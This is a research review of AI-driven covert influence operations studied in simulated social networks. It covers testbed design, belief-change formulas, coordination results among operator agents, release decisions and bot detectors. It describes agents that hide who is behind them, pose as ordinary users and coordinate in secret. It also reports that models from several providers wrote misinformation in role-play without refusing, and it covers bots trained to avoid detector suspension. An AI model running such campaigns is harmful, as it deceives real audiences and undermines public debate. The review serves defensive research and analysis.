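# Building AI propaganda agents for safety research: benefits, misuse risks and release rules

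## What an offensive influence agent is and why researchers build one

An offensive influence agent is software that runs a social media account in order to change what an audience believes or does. It is built around a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to produce text of its own. In 2025 and 2026, several university groups built such agents and ran them on artificial social networks, where other software plays the audience. The word "offensive" is used as in computer security, where it means that the agent plays the attacker so that defenders can study the attack.

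An *information operation*, or influence operation, is an organised and usually covert campaign to change what a population believes or does. Such campaigns existed long before AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that relied partly on its chatbot, ChatGPT. People in Russia used it to write posts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute, and told it to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. People ran that campaign, and the model helped with the writing. An *operator agent* takes over more of the work by controlling an account and using it to post, reply and share for the campaign.

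Influence agents vary in how much they decide for themselves. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) used fixed programs to control what each account does and gave the language model limited tasks, such as writing posts and identifying the dominant narrative. They call their set-up "AI-enabled or hybrid" rather than fully autonomous. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) gave their agents more freedom to act. The model chooses whether to post, comment, re-share or follow, without human direction.

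The *simulated population* is the set of accounts that stand in for ordinary users. The *testbed* consists of the imitation platform, the simulated population, the operator agents and the instruments that measure what happens.

### One run in outline

Researchers begin each run by writing a goal. Orlando and colleagues told their operators to promote a political candidate and to spread a hashtag that only the operators knew at the start. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) set goals such as lowering trust in public institutions or raising support for eating insects. The researchers also create the audience, giving each simulated user a persona and a place in the follower network.

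The run then proceeds in rounds. In each round, some accounts see part of the platform and may act on it. The operator agents post and reply, and so do the simulated users, who are not part of the campaign. A feed rule determines which posts reach whom. This step matters because a campaign can publish a great deal that nobody sees. Olejnik and colleagues therefore let a post affect a simulated user only after the system has recorded that the user encountered it.

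The testbeds measure belief differently. Buitrago López and colleagues ask the language model, while it plays a given user, whether a statement is true or false. They ask before the user has seen any campaign material and at four points afterwards, each time supplying the posts that the user has read so far. Olejnik and colleagues instead have a second model rate each post that a user encounters, and a fixed formula then adjusts that user's belief score on a scale from 0 to 10. The formula means that the researchers decide in advance how much factors such as trust in the source or repetition count, whereas questioning leaves any change of belief to the language model.

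A change in belief during the run does not yet show that the campaign caused it. Simulated opinions drift on their own. When Buitrago López and colleagues ran their networks with no operators at all, agreement with one narrative fell over time while agreement with another rose. So researchers run the simulation a second time without operator agents and keep everything else the same. This second run is the *matched baseline*, and the campaign's effect is the difference between the two. Olejnik and colleagues call it directional lift and compute it from the average belief of the simulated users:

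lift = q × [(active end − active start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

Here q is +1 if the campaign aims to raise the belief and −1 if it aims to lower it. As an invented example, suppose a campaign aims to reduce trust in the courts, and average trust starts at 6.0 in both runs. It ends at 5.4 with operators and at 5.8 without them. Trust fell by 0.6 in the active run, but 0.2 of that would have happened anyway, so the lift is 0.4. Because language models' output varies from run to run, researchers repeat the comparison with several random starting points.

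Orlando and colleagues use "baseline" for the simplest of their three operator conditions, in which the campaign is already running. Comparisons with this baseline can therefore show what better organisation adds to a campaign, but not how a campaign affects a network that had no campaign before.

### What makes it propaganda if no real person is deceived

There is something odd about calling any of this propaganda. The audience consists of software, and nobody has come to hold a false belief.

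The usual definitions of propaganda focus on what the sender is trying to do. *Slopaganda* (2025), an essay on propaganda and generative AI, defines it as "the intentional manipulation of beliefs to achieve political ends". Jowett and O'Donnell's definition, which the University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* reproduces, describes a deliberate and systematic "attempt" to shape perceptions and direct behaviour. An attempt that fails or reaches no one still counts. Both definitions also include openly attributed propaganda, such as a government poster with the ministry's name on it. The testbeds simulate covert propaganda, which differs in how the sender behaves.

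Platforms apply the same test. Goldstein (2024) explains in *Old Meets New in Online Influence* that influence operations break platform rules because the accounts pretend to be people they are not, whatever they post about. Meta, which owns Facebook, defines "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. The Burke Institute shows why content is a poor test. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, many from real academic work. Much of the text may have been sound, but the deception lay in who had posted it and why.

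Three features of an operator agent's conduct carry over into a simulation: it pursues a goal that someone else set, it coordinates or is coordinated out of the audience's sight, and it presents itself as an ordinary user. All three are part of the design in *IO Factory*, where operators appear on the platform as public accounts while a manager component, which never posts, sends them private directives. An agent that argued for eating insects under a label naming its sponsor would merely be persuading, and one that repeated a wrong figure about insect protein because the model had got it wrong would be making an error. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) also uses intent to separate disinformation from misinformation.

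Of the three features, only the hidden source seems essential to a covert campaign. Fake accounts are common but not necessary. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) reports that Facebook defined "influence operations" as organised attempts to "manipulate or corrupt public debate" for a strategic aim, a definition that does not mention fake accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), by Jonas Kunst and colleagues, considers campaigns in which real people post centrally produced AI text from their own accounts, and suggests that the core moral concern may be deception about where the influence comes from. The agents also do not need to know about one another. In the simplest condition that Orlando and colleagues ran, each operator had the goal but no list of its teammates. Ten such agents still make up a campaign because one hidden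 author gave them the same instructions.

An obvious objection is that a language model has no political aims, and the researcher who wrote its goal doesn't share that goal. *Slopaganda*'s definition requires intention, and on a strict reading nobody in the laboratory has the required intention. One way around this is to define the conduct by its function. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts as deception any signal that leads a receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the sender, whether or not the sender intends it. Whether a simulated user has beliefs is a separate question, but the testbed records something that plays that role. Perhaps the closest comparison is a forged banknote that a central bank prints to test its scanners. The note has every feature of a forgery except a victim, so the bank should keep track of where it goes.

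### Two reasons for building one, and the worry

The first reason is that nobody can rerun a real campaign under different conditions. Buitrago López and colleagues point out that most evidence about influence operations comes from observation, so it cannot show what would have happened if the attacker had controlled half as many accounts or the platform had stepped in earlier. In a testbed, a researcher can change one of these conditions and keep the rest the same.

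The second reason is that data on real campaigns are scarce. Platforms restrict access to their records, and a campaign may run across several platforms at once. Olejnik and colleagues note that researchers, journalists and civil-society groups may never see how a campaign's accounts relate to each other over time, and that the signals that reveal it may become clear only when it is over. A testbed records everything that happens on it, but its platform is invented, so data about real platforms remain scarce.

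Some researchers add that there may be little to observe yet. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate, and adapt to their audience with minimal human oversight. Defenders cannot see how such a group would make its decisions, and the researchers conclude that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into its behaviour. The later study by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. If none are doing so yet, defenders who want examples to study have to build them.

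The case for building an attacker is that it lets defenders prepare for tactics they have not yet met. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) go further and claim that researchers who have never built a deceptive system cannot develop methods to detect one. That claim is too strong, because Meta has reported taking down more than 200 hostile networks since 2017, including covert influence operations, and OpenAI uncovered the Burke Institute campaign by investigating posts that real operators had generated.

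A system that finds what works on a simulated public may also find what works on a real one. Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge this risk when they write that their results "have two sides". Starace and colleagues argue more generally that deceptive techniques developed in harmless settings transfer directly to harmful ones. Their review of 18 papers on deception in games shows that the methods are alike, but not that a method that fools a simulated voter will fool a human.

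That gap matters a good deal, but not equally to attackers and defenders. Someone searching for persuasive messages needs a simulated population that reacts as people do. Someone testing a detector of coordinated accounts mainly needs operator agents that behave as real operators would, and can tolerate a less realistic audience. A testbed could in principle be good for testing detectors but poor for finding persuasive messages.

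Work that helps both attackers and defenders is *dual-use*. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of the problem in language technology, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of artefacts "that were developed without harmful intent". Operator agents meet that definition, but they already do a propagandist's job. A translation program needs some adapting before a propagandist can use it, whereas an operator agent needs only a different audience. Starace and colleagues would therefore classify such research by what it could enable rather than by the researcher's motives.

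### What a project can publish or withhold

A research group can usually publish some parts of a project and hold back others. These parts, called *release layers*, differ in how useful they are to defenders and to attackers.

| Release layer | What a defender could gain | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Paper: the method and main findings | Grounds for judging the threat and criticising the study | A general idea of which strategies deserve a try |
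| Detailed results: the effect of each tactic under each condition | Priorities for detection, and a check on the paper's conclusions | A ranking of tactics |
| Code: the simulator and the software that runs the operators | A practice range for detectors and countermeasures | A place to rehearse, and parts of a working campaign system |
| Prompts: the written instructions that steer the agents | Exact replication, and a view of how little or how much steering an operator needs | Tested instructions to try on other models |
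| Tuned weights: the numerical parameters of a model retrained for the task | A specimen to study, and a source of test material | The trained capability itself, on a private machine |
| Logs: the record of who posted what, who saw it and what followed | Labelled examples for training and testing detectors | A stock of finished posts, with notes on which ones worked |

Groups already divide their work along these lines, but they make different choices about what to release. Orlando and colleagues released their code and an interactive dashboard showing what the agents wrote, and put the prompts in an appendix. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how planted posts can manipulate AI search engines, publishes its measurements but withholds the templates for generating content and any tooling that would make misuse easier. Among security papers on AI agents that carry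 out hacking tasks, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found that 27 released their source code or prompts and 27 withheld them. That count combines code and prompts, so it doesn't show how many groups released their code but withheld their prompts.

Tuned weights differ from the other layers in practice because no company can cut off a model running on someone's own computer. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the Burke Institute posts because their owners depended on its service. Not every project tunes a model, though. The agents of Buitrago López and colleagues, for instance, use a general-purpose commercial model and steer it towards the campaign's goal with prompts alone, so the prompts contain much of what would otherwise be in the tuned weights.

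Releasing one layer can also reveal another. *IO Factory* records each run's prompts and model settings in its audit trail, which is good scientific practice. But if a group with such a system withheld its prompts and published its complete logs to help people who build detectors, the logs would reveal the prompts.

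## Experiments with simulated campaigns and what they measured

Between October 2025 and October 2026, four research groups published experiments in which software agents tried to sway a simulated population. Three of the groups appeared earlier in this report: Orlando and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of Naples; Buitrago López and colleagues at the University of Murcia in Spain; and Olejnik and colleagues, who built IO Factory. In the most recent paper, *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put a few agents with fixed extreme views among about a hundred ordinary ones.

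The experiments vary widely in size and in what counts as success for the attacker. The second difference matters more when interpreting the results.

| Study | Accounts in a run | Share working for the campaign | Language model | Repetitions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | 50 | 20% | Llama 3.3 70B | 10 per condition | Coordination among operators, spread of a hashtag |
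| Buitrago López and colleagues | 1,000 | 0% to 45% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 per condition | Reach, agreement with a narrative |
| Olejnik and colleagues | 11,000 | 9% | Gemma 4 31B | 13 matched pairs | Position on a belief scale |
| Chen and colleagues | 104 | 0% to 10% | Five models, compared | 3 per condition | Answers to attitude questions, cooperation in a game |

### Coordination without a script

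Orlando and colleagues studied how well operator agents coordinate without a scripted campaign. Their simulation of X, formerly Twitter, runs 50 agents for 50 rounds. Each agent has a persona, a memory of its earlier interactions and a feed. Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, the university's news article about the work, that 10 agents were operators promoting a fictitious candidate and 40 were ordinary users. The researchers modelled the ordinary users on real Twitter accounts from a dataset on the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary users hold political views that fit the campaign's message, and half oppose it.

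In the simplest condition, the operators know only the goal and the hashtag. In the next, they also have a list of their teammates. In the most structured condition, they have the list and hold a private discussion every five rounds, where they review how their recent posts performed and each propose three strategies. A separate coordinating agent, which never posts, merges the proposals into a ranked list of five and sends it to all the operators.

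| Measure | Goal only | Goal and list of teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | – |
| Density of links within the group | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Reciprocity of those links | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39 to 0.41 |
| Similarity of the posts they wrote | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
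| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

A comment or re-share counts as a link between two members of a group. Density is the proportion of possible links that occurred, and reciprocity measures how many of those links ran in both directions. The similarity and overlap scores have a maximum of 1, which would mean identical posts (for similarity) or identical choices of what to re-share (for overlap).

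Giving operators a list of their teammates was enough to produce most of the gain in network coordination. Joint planning did not increase density or reciprocity further, but it made the operators' posts more alike and increased the overlap in what they re-shared. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents may not need a central commander to act as a team. In the logs, operators often justified a re-share by pointing out that teammates had already engaged with the post. The model that chose the action also wrote the justification, so the justification may not describe what produced the choice.

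Giving an agent a list of allies is close to telling it to help them, which makes this result less surprising. Orlando and colleagues say they gave the agents no explicit coordination guidelines in any condition, but each agent with the list had the task of making a hashtag popular and the names of nine others with the same task. Even without the list, operators directed 83% of their re-shares to one another, presumably because their teammates' posts served their shared goal.

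The comparison with ordinary users also needs care. Ten operators have 90 possible directed links, whereas 40 ordinary users have 1,560, so a small group reaches a high density much more easily. The researchers list this saturation among their limits and also consider ten runs per condition too few for testing the network measures. For the similarity scores, they pooled all pairs of posts or agents, and with such a large sample even the difference between 0.86 and 0.87 is highly significant (p < 0.001). However, posts from the same run influence each other, so the pairs are far from independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

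Ordinary users responded less than the operators did. As the campaign became more organised, the average number of re-shares by ordinary users per operator post rose from 0.75 to 1.02 and then to 1.19, while comments stayed at about 0.33. The average size of a *cascade*, the tree of re-shares and replies that starts from one post, rose from 3.74 posts to 4.37. The operators' audience did not become more diverse.

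The campaign hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts when operators had only the goal and in 54% when they planned together. Both figures include the operators' own posts, and the goal-only figure varied widely between runs (standard deviation 19 percentage points). Users who already agreed with the campaign adopted the hashtag sooner and in larger numbers than those who opposed it. How long users took to adopt the hashtag after first interacting with an operator did not differ significantly between conditions. Better organisation seems to have produced more activity around the hashtag without making each contact more effective.

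Orlando and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them operators, for 300 rounds, and Ballon reports that the results were consistent. The main findings rest on one language model and one hashtag. Agents using smaller models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, often failed to write campaign posts that fitted the conversation. The simulated platform has no moderators or account suspensions, and operators make up a larger share of accounts than in real campaigns. For these reasons, the researchers present their results as comparisons between ways of organising a campaign, not as estimates of real-world impact.

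The experiments did not measure belief. A simulated user who repeats a hashtag may agree with it or may only be joining the conversation.

### Reach and belief come apart

Buitrago López and colleagues measured exposure and belief separately. Each of the 1,000 accounts in their network has a persona and sees only posts and replies from the accounts it follows. Accounts read, post, share and like with probabilities that depend on their personas' demographic traits.

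The researchers assembled three types of campaign from DISARM, a public catalogue of influence techniques. *Narrative Release* introduces a new story, here one about immigration that the researchers chose in advance. *Narrative Support* identifies the dominant story in a discussion, here about China, Europe and the United States, and amplifies it. *Counter-Narrative Reaction* also identifies the dominant story, here in a discussion of the Russia–Ukraine war, but replies to posts that express it with an opposing one. For each type, the researchers set the operators' share of accounts at 0%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 45%, and ran each setting with five random seeds. They describe the higher shares as stress tests.

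*Reach* is the fraction of ordinary accounts that read at least one message by an operator. A single message is enough, so an account that reads one such message among hundreds counts the same as one that reads little else.

Each time they check a simulated user's belief in the campaign's narrative, the researchers ask five questions. Two use a graded scale and three require a yes-or-no or true-or-false answer. The answers become five numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers then compare the set from before exposure, P, with the set from the end of the run, Q, using a standard measure of difference called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

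JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

D(P‖M) is the sum, over the five entries, of Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ), and D(Q‖M) is the same sum with Q in place of P. The result is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they diverge.

This measure is slightly awkward for the purpose because it shows how far the answers moved but not in which direction. The researchers also normalise both sets of answers before comparing them. If that means dividing each set by its total, as is usual with this measure, a user whose five answers all rose from 0.3 to 0.6 would score zero, because the proportions between the answers stayed the same. However, the researchers also plot users' average agreement with each narrative, and those curves can support their main conclusions about belief.

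With few operators, the new immigration story's reach was low and erratic. It spread to over 80% of ordinary accounts only once operators made up 30% of the network. Without operators, agreement with the story fell over time. A small campaign mostly slowed that fall, while a large one made agreement rise.

Amplifying an existing story gave a very different pattern. Reach was typically above 80%, even with a small share of operators. But agreement with the story rose even without a campaign, and the operators added only a little to that rise. A platform that judged this campaign by the size of its audience would have greatly overestimated its effect on beliefs.

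Operators who replied to a dominant story gained reach and changed beliefs. When operators made up 4% of accounts, four of the five runs passed 90% reach. Agreement with the original story rose when no operators were present and fell at every operator share above zero, substantially at the highest shares.

The experiments by Buitrago López and colleagues cannot show which type of campaign is strongest. Each type had its own topic, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the subject. In the paper's summary they come close to calling counter-messaging the strongest, but in the body they say the comparison holds only for the scenarios they tested. Underlying drift also complicates the comparison, because when agreement with a story is already rising, a campaign that pushes it up has less room to show an effect than one that pushes it down. Gemini's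 agreement may also be easier to reduce for some of these narratives than for others, whoever argues against them. Ranking the three types would take an experiment that runs each of them on each topic.

The belief curves are also hard to interpret because the researchers assessed belief only among accounts that the operation had reached. In a run without operators, no accounts are reached, so the baseline must come from a group selected in some other way. Where reach was low, as in the small immigration campaigns, the accounts that saw the material may have differed from the rest in their network position. The researchers list other limits: the simulation has no moderation or recommendation system, they did not isolate the effect of the operators' position among the followers, and asking a model what its character believes does not explain how a belief changes.

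### A formula for changing minds

Olejnik and colleagues leave the last step, the change of belief itself, to IO Factory's fixed formula.

The system runs on OASIS, a social media simulator whose developers reported in 2024 that it could run a million agents. OASIS supplies the accounts, follower links, posts, comments, likes and feeds. Olejnik and colleagues added the campaign and the rules for what counts as an encounter and how beliefs change. Because the platform and the campaign are separate, a researcher can change the feed and rerun the same campaign. The campaign and its matched baseline go through the same ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation.

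Once the system has recorded that a user encountered a post, a judging model rates how relevant the post is to the belief under study, which way it points, how persuasive it is and how confident the rating is. If the post is relevant and the ratings are strong enough, the user's belief changes by an amount Δ:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The calculation applies to one user, one belief and one encounter with a post. The paper gives no values for these factors, so the numbers in the right-hand column are invented for illustration. They describe a user's first encounter with a post attacking public institutions.

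| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | How persuasive the judging model rates the post | 0.6 |
| τ | How much the user trusts the post's source | 0.5 |
| u | How strongly this user's beliefs respond in general | 1.0 |
| r | Weight for repetition, which shrinks when the user sees the same post again | 1.0 |
| λ | How fast this particular belief can change | 0.2 |
| d | Direction of the post: here −1, because it lowers trust | −1 |
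| γ | The judging model's confidence in its reading of the post | 0.8 |

Multiplying these gives Δ = 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.2 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.048. If the user's trust was 6.0 on the scale from 0 to 10, it falls to 5.952. The system changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 10 to 10.

If the user meets the same post again, the repetition weight becomes

r = max(ρmin, ρⁿ)

where n is the number of earlier encounters with that post, ρ is the rate at which the weight decays and ρmin is the lowest value it can take. With invented values of ρ = 0.5 and ρmin = 0.1, the second encounter has a weight of 0.5 and lowers trust by 0.024. The third has a weight of 0.25 and lowers it by 0.012. After three encounters trust stands at 5.916. Repetition still helps the campaign, but each repeat counts for less.

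Because the factors are multiplied, the effect is zero if any one of them is zero. A user with no trust in the source doesn't change their belief, however persuasive the post is. The formula has no separate term for the user's current belief, so a strong supporter of public institutions shifts as much as a weak one unless the researchers build that difference into u.

The main experiments had 10,000 simulated users and, in the active runs, 1,000 operators. One campaign tried to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia. Another tried to lower trust in public institutions. Directional lift, which counts only movement beyond that in the matched baseline, was 0.132 for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for the campaign against public institutions.

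These shifts are about 1% to 3% of the 0-to-10 scale, and the campaigns needed one operator for every ten users to produce them. The average effect of the strongest campaign would move someone from 6.0 to about 5.7.

The shifts were small but very consistent. When Olejnik and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of the difference in each of the 13 pairs, the result was almost never as large as the real one (p < 0.001 for each belief, after correcting for three tests). With only 13 pairs, a p-value that low requires all or nearly all of them to have moved in the campaign's direction. The test treats each pair of runs as one observation, which avoids the problem with pooled posts in the USC study.

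A shift towards the campaign's goal was to be expected, though, because the formula moves a user in that direction whenever the judging model rates a post relevant, confident and favourable to the goal. If the operators write such posts and users see them, average belief will shift unless ordinary users post enough in the other direction. The size of the shift depends on settings such as λ. Doubling λ would double each step, except for users at the ends of the scale. The experiment therefore shows that the whole chain from campaign goal to recorded belief works, but it provides little evidence of how persuasive AI agents are. Olejnik and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

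In the campaign to raise support for eating insects and trust in Russia, the system processed about 495,000 encounters for each belief, or roughly 50 per user. About 29% of the encounters changed a user's support for eating insects, and 34% changed trust in Russia. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of some 597,000 encounters changed the user's belief. That subject also came up in 43% of the ordinary users' posts that the researchers measured, compared with 3% for Russia and 1% for eating insects. Users wrote about Russia about three times as often as about eating insects, but the lift was almost the same for both, so the amount of discussion was a poor guide to the change in belief.

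An average can also hide differences in how much each user's beliefs changed. At the end of the runs about public institutions, a measure of the spread of users' beliefs was 22% higher with operators than without (4.714 against 3.865). The campaign seems to have left users further apart rather than shifting everyone a little. In the two-belief campaign, the increase was only 5%.

Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge their dependence on language models. In the reported runs, Gemma 4 31B writes the operators' posts, plays the ordinary users and judges persuasiveness. A post may therefore score well because the model that rates it also wrote it, regardless of how people would react. The researchers want to check the ratings against human judgements and repeat the experiments with other models. Preliminary runs show that the system works with Qwen and GLM models, but not that the results stay the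 same.

They also ran the system once at ten times the size, with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators. The paper presents this run as a demonstration that the software can handle that scale. Olejnik, in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, goes a little further and describes the results of the larger runs as consistent with those of the smaller ones. The evidence about belief comes from the matched runs with 10,000 users, so the large run should count as an engineering test. The system was "autonomous", as his title puts it, only during a run. Before each run, people chose the beliefs, the direction of change and the limits on what agents could do. The manager and operators then worked without further instructions.

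### A few agents that never give way

Chen and colleagues simulated extremists that keep pushing a position and never change their own, as some accounts do in every influence campaign. Social scientists have long studied such "zealots" in mathematical models, where an explicit rule determines how much one person influences another. Chen and colleagues asked what happens when the influence comes through written language and a language model generates the response. The simulated extremists are not a full covert campaign, because they have no hidden manager and nothing in the design depends on their concealing who they are.

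Each simulation has 104 agents in a network where agents have six neighbours on average. Five of the agents are normally extremists, instructed to answer at one end of a seven-point scale and to win others over. Ordinary agents have varied personas and keep a diary of their beliefs, which they can draw on in later rounds. The researchers used three scenarios about opinions (a congressional election, a financial crisis and an epidemic) and a fourth in which agents play a repeated game.

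In the opinion scenarios, the outcome is the *drift* of the population towards the extremists:

drift = σ × (average answer at the end − average answer at the start)

The sign σ is +1 if the extremists always answer 7 and −1 if they always answer 1, so a positive drift means movement towards them. The average includes the extremists themselves, which inflates it slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore split the drift into two parts:

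drift = (1 − ρ) × ordinary agents' drift + ρ × σ × (extremists' answer − average answer at the start)

In this formula, ρ is the extremists' share of the population and is unrelated to the decay rate in IO Factory. With five extremists among 104 agents, it is 0.048. In the election scenario with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ordinary agents drifted by 2.716 points. The extremists' own answers contributed 0.197 points to the total drift of 2.782, so nearly all of the movement was among the ordinary agents.

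The drift was almost as large with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, at 2.894 and 2.861 points. On one question, the average willingness of GPT-5.5 agents to share an unverified claim of election fraud rose from 1.8 to 4.9 out of 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents drifted only 0.899 points in total. After the first round they had moved 2.534 points, almost as far as the others, but they then moved most of the way back, so a single measurement after that round would have missed the difference between the models.

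In the simulated financial crisis, the number of extremists hardly mattered. Ordinary agents drifted by 2.790 points with one extremist, 2.800 with five and 2.761 with ten. Since adding extremists did not increase the drift, the extremists may not have caused it, and the result is doubtful evidence that a single committed agitator can turn a whole society.

One possible explanation is that, in the default setting, any agent the extremist narrative reaches passes it on permanently, so a single source may be enough to reach almost everyone in a network of 104. Another is that agents would have drifted anyway as they reflected in their diaries and answered the same questions again. Chen and colleagues cannot rule this out because they compare the final answers with a survey taken before the interaction began, not with a matched run without extremists. They acknowledge using a single survey as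 the reference. A matched run matters because, in the Murcia experiments, agreement with a narrative changed even with no operators present.

The epidemic scenario has the same weakness. Total drift ranged from 3.109 to 3.662 points across six combinations of where the extremists sat in the network and how their messages spread. Readers can compare these combinations, but can't tell from them how much of the drift the extremists caused.

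Only the game has a proper baseline. Chen and colleagues used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate earn 3 points each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. Over five rounds with GPT-5.5, agents cooperated in 95.4% of their moves without extremists and in 83.0% with them. Some of that fall is automatic because the extremists, who make up five of the 104 players, always defect. If the other agents had cooperated as often as before, the rate would have been about 91%, assuming that extremists play as many games as other agents. The remaining eight percentage points come from ordinary agents who stopped cooperating. This effect is smaller than the drift in the opinion scenarios but much better supported.

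Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models' safety training had interfered. The extremists' instructions called for claims of election fraud, rumours that could start a bank run and medical misinformation, all of which fall under the providers' safety policies. None of the experiments triggered a guardrail, and the election records contain no refusals or disclaimers. This helped the experimenters, since refusals would have distorted the results, but it also means that models from several companies produced this material when asked to play a role in a simulation. A provider can still step in afterwards, as OpenAI did with the Burke Institute campaign.

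### Success in a model world

The drift in the election scenario was close to half the length of the answer scale for three of the four models. The largest lift in IO Factory was about 3% of its scale, although operators made up a larger share of the population. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers chose to represent a change of mind. In the election scenario, the model answers the questions afresh after reading the extremists' material, while in IO Factory a formula lets each encounter move a belief by a small step. The gap between the results therefore doesn't show that extremists are many times more persuasive than professional propagandists.

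Comparisons within a single simulated world are more useful, especially when everything else stays the same. Two examples are the gain from a list of teammates and the gap between seeing a campaign's material and believing it. Even these results describe only what an attacker achieves in a world the researchers built, where a language model generates the audience's words and opinions.

The simulated world is also unusually favourable to attackers, because none of the four experiments includes moderators who remove accounts or a rival campaign that organises a response. Olejnik and colleagues plan to add moderation and counter-campaigns, and Buitrago López and colleagues want to use their system to evaluate defensive measures.

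## Whether simulated attackers help defenders and how far results carry over to people

The main proposal for using simulated attackers in defence comes from Schroeder and colleagues, whose article on malicious AI swarms appeared in *Science* in January 2026. They want platforms to monitor live traffic for groups of accounts that act together. They argue that such monitoring works only if its designers anticipate future tactics, which simulation could reveal in advance. Researchers would build a synthetic network that copies a platform's follower structure, posting rhythm and feed rules, release hostile agents into it, and use the recorded activity to readjust the detectors. Repeating the exercise would show where the defences fail and how persuasive the agents can be.

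The 2025 preprint called for "high-fidelity" simulations before each election. The published article keeps the idea but drops the phrase and the timetable. Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and Jonas Kunst, who co-wrote the article, went on to build IO Factory with Olejnik and others. IO Factory is software that implements the attacking half of the proposal.

To test the benefit to defenders fairly directly, researchers could train one detector on simulated campaigns and another on records of past real ones, then try both on a new real campaign. The most relevant detection studies of 2026 address different parts of this question, but none includes this experiment.

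### What detectors gain from simulated bots

A bot detector is a program that sorts accounts into automated and human ones, using their profiles, posts, activity or links. Its *precision* is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, and its *recall* is the share of bots that it flags. The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

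Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, tested a detector on two datasets, one containing a real botnet and the other a simulated one. The real-botnet dataset, Fox8-23, has 1,140 Twitter accounts that posted text from a language model and the same number of genuine users. The simulated-botnet dataset, BotSim-24, has 1,906 bots and 1,000 genuine users. The detector classified 98.5% of accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it separately on each dataset, so the results show that both botnets are detectable, but not that training on simulated bots helps a detector find real ones.

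The researchers also ran the detector with only some of the information, which shows how differently the two botnets stand out.

| Information available to the detector | Accuracy on the real botnet | Accuracy on the simulated botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, activity and posts | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Activity only (the order of posts, shares and replies) | 88.2% | 55.0% |

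A detector using only account activity identified most accounts in the real botnet but did little better than chance on the simulated one. Profiles alone were almost enough to identify the bots in both sets. In the simulated set, this may reflect how the builders filled in the profiles rather than how campaigns behave, in which case a detector could score 99% by recognising profiles made by the simulator.

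Simulated data still seem to contain some information about which detectors are good. Wang and colleagues compared 14 detectors or variants, and the same two came first and second on both the real and the simulated botnet. Across all 14, the rank correlation between published accuracies on the two botnets is about 0.6, where 1 would mean an identical order. But one detector that tracks changes in the network over time scored 56% on the real botnet and 84% on the simulated one, while another, based on a language model, scored 90% on the real botnet and 49% on the simulated one. Part of the difference may come from the platform, because BotSim-24 imitates Reddit rather than Twitter. Because of this mismatch, *CSC* (2026), a study of a detector for Twitter-style data, used BotSim-24 only as a side check.

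High accuracy on a balanced test set can also mislead. On the real botnet, the detector's scores correspond to 3 missed bots and 4 wrongly flagged users among 456 test accounts. If 100 of a platform's 10,000 accounts were such bots and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 174 genuine users, so nearly two out of three flagged accounts would be genuine.

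*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. It analyses a five-day experiment on DartPost, a mock social network that researchers use because the large platforms ban bots. Eighty bots ran four campaigns, including one for a wealth tax and one on the safety of genetically modified food. The experimenters recruited 225 participants, of whom 86 took an active part. The software that controlled the bots had been trained on simulated accounts, with rewards for influence and penalties when a detector suspended one of its accounts.

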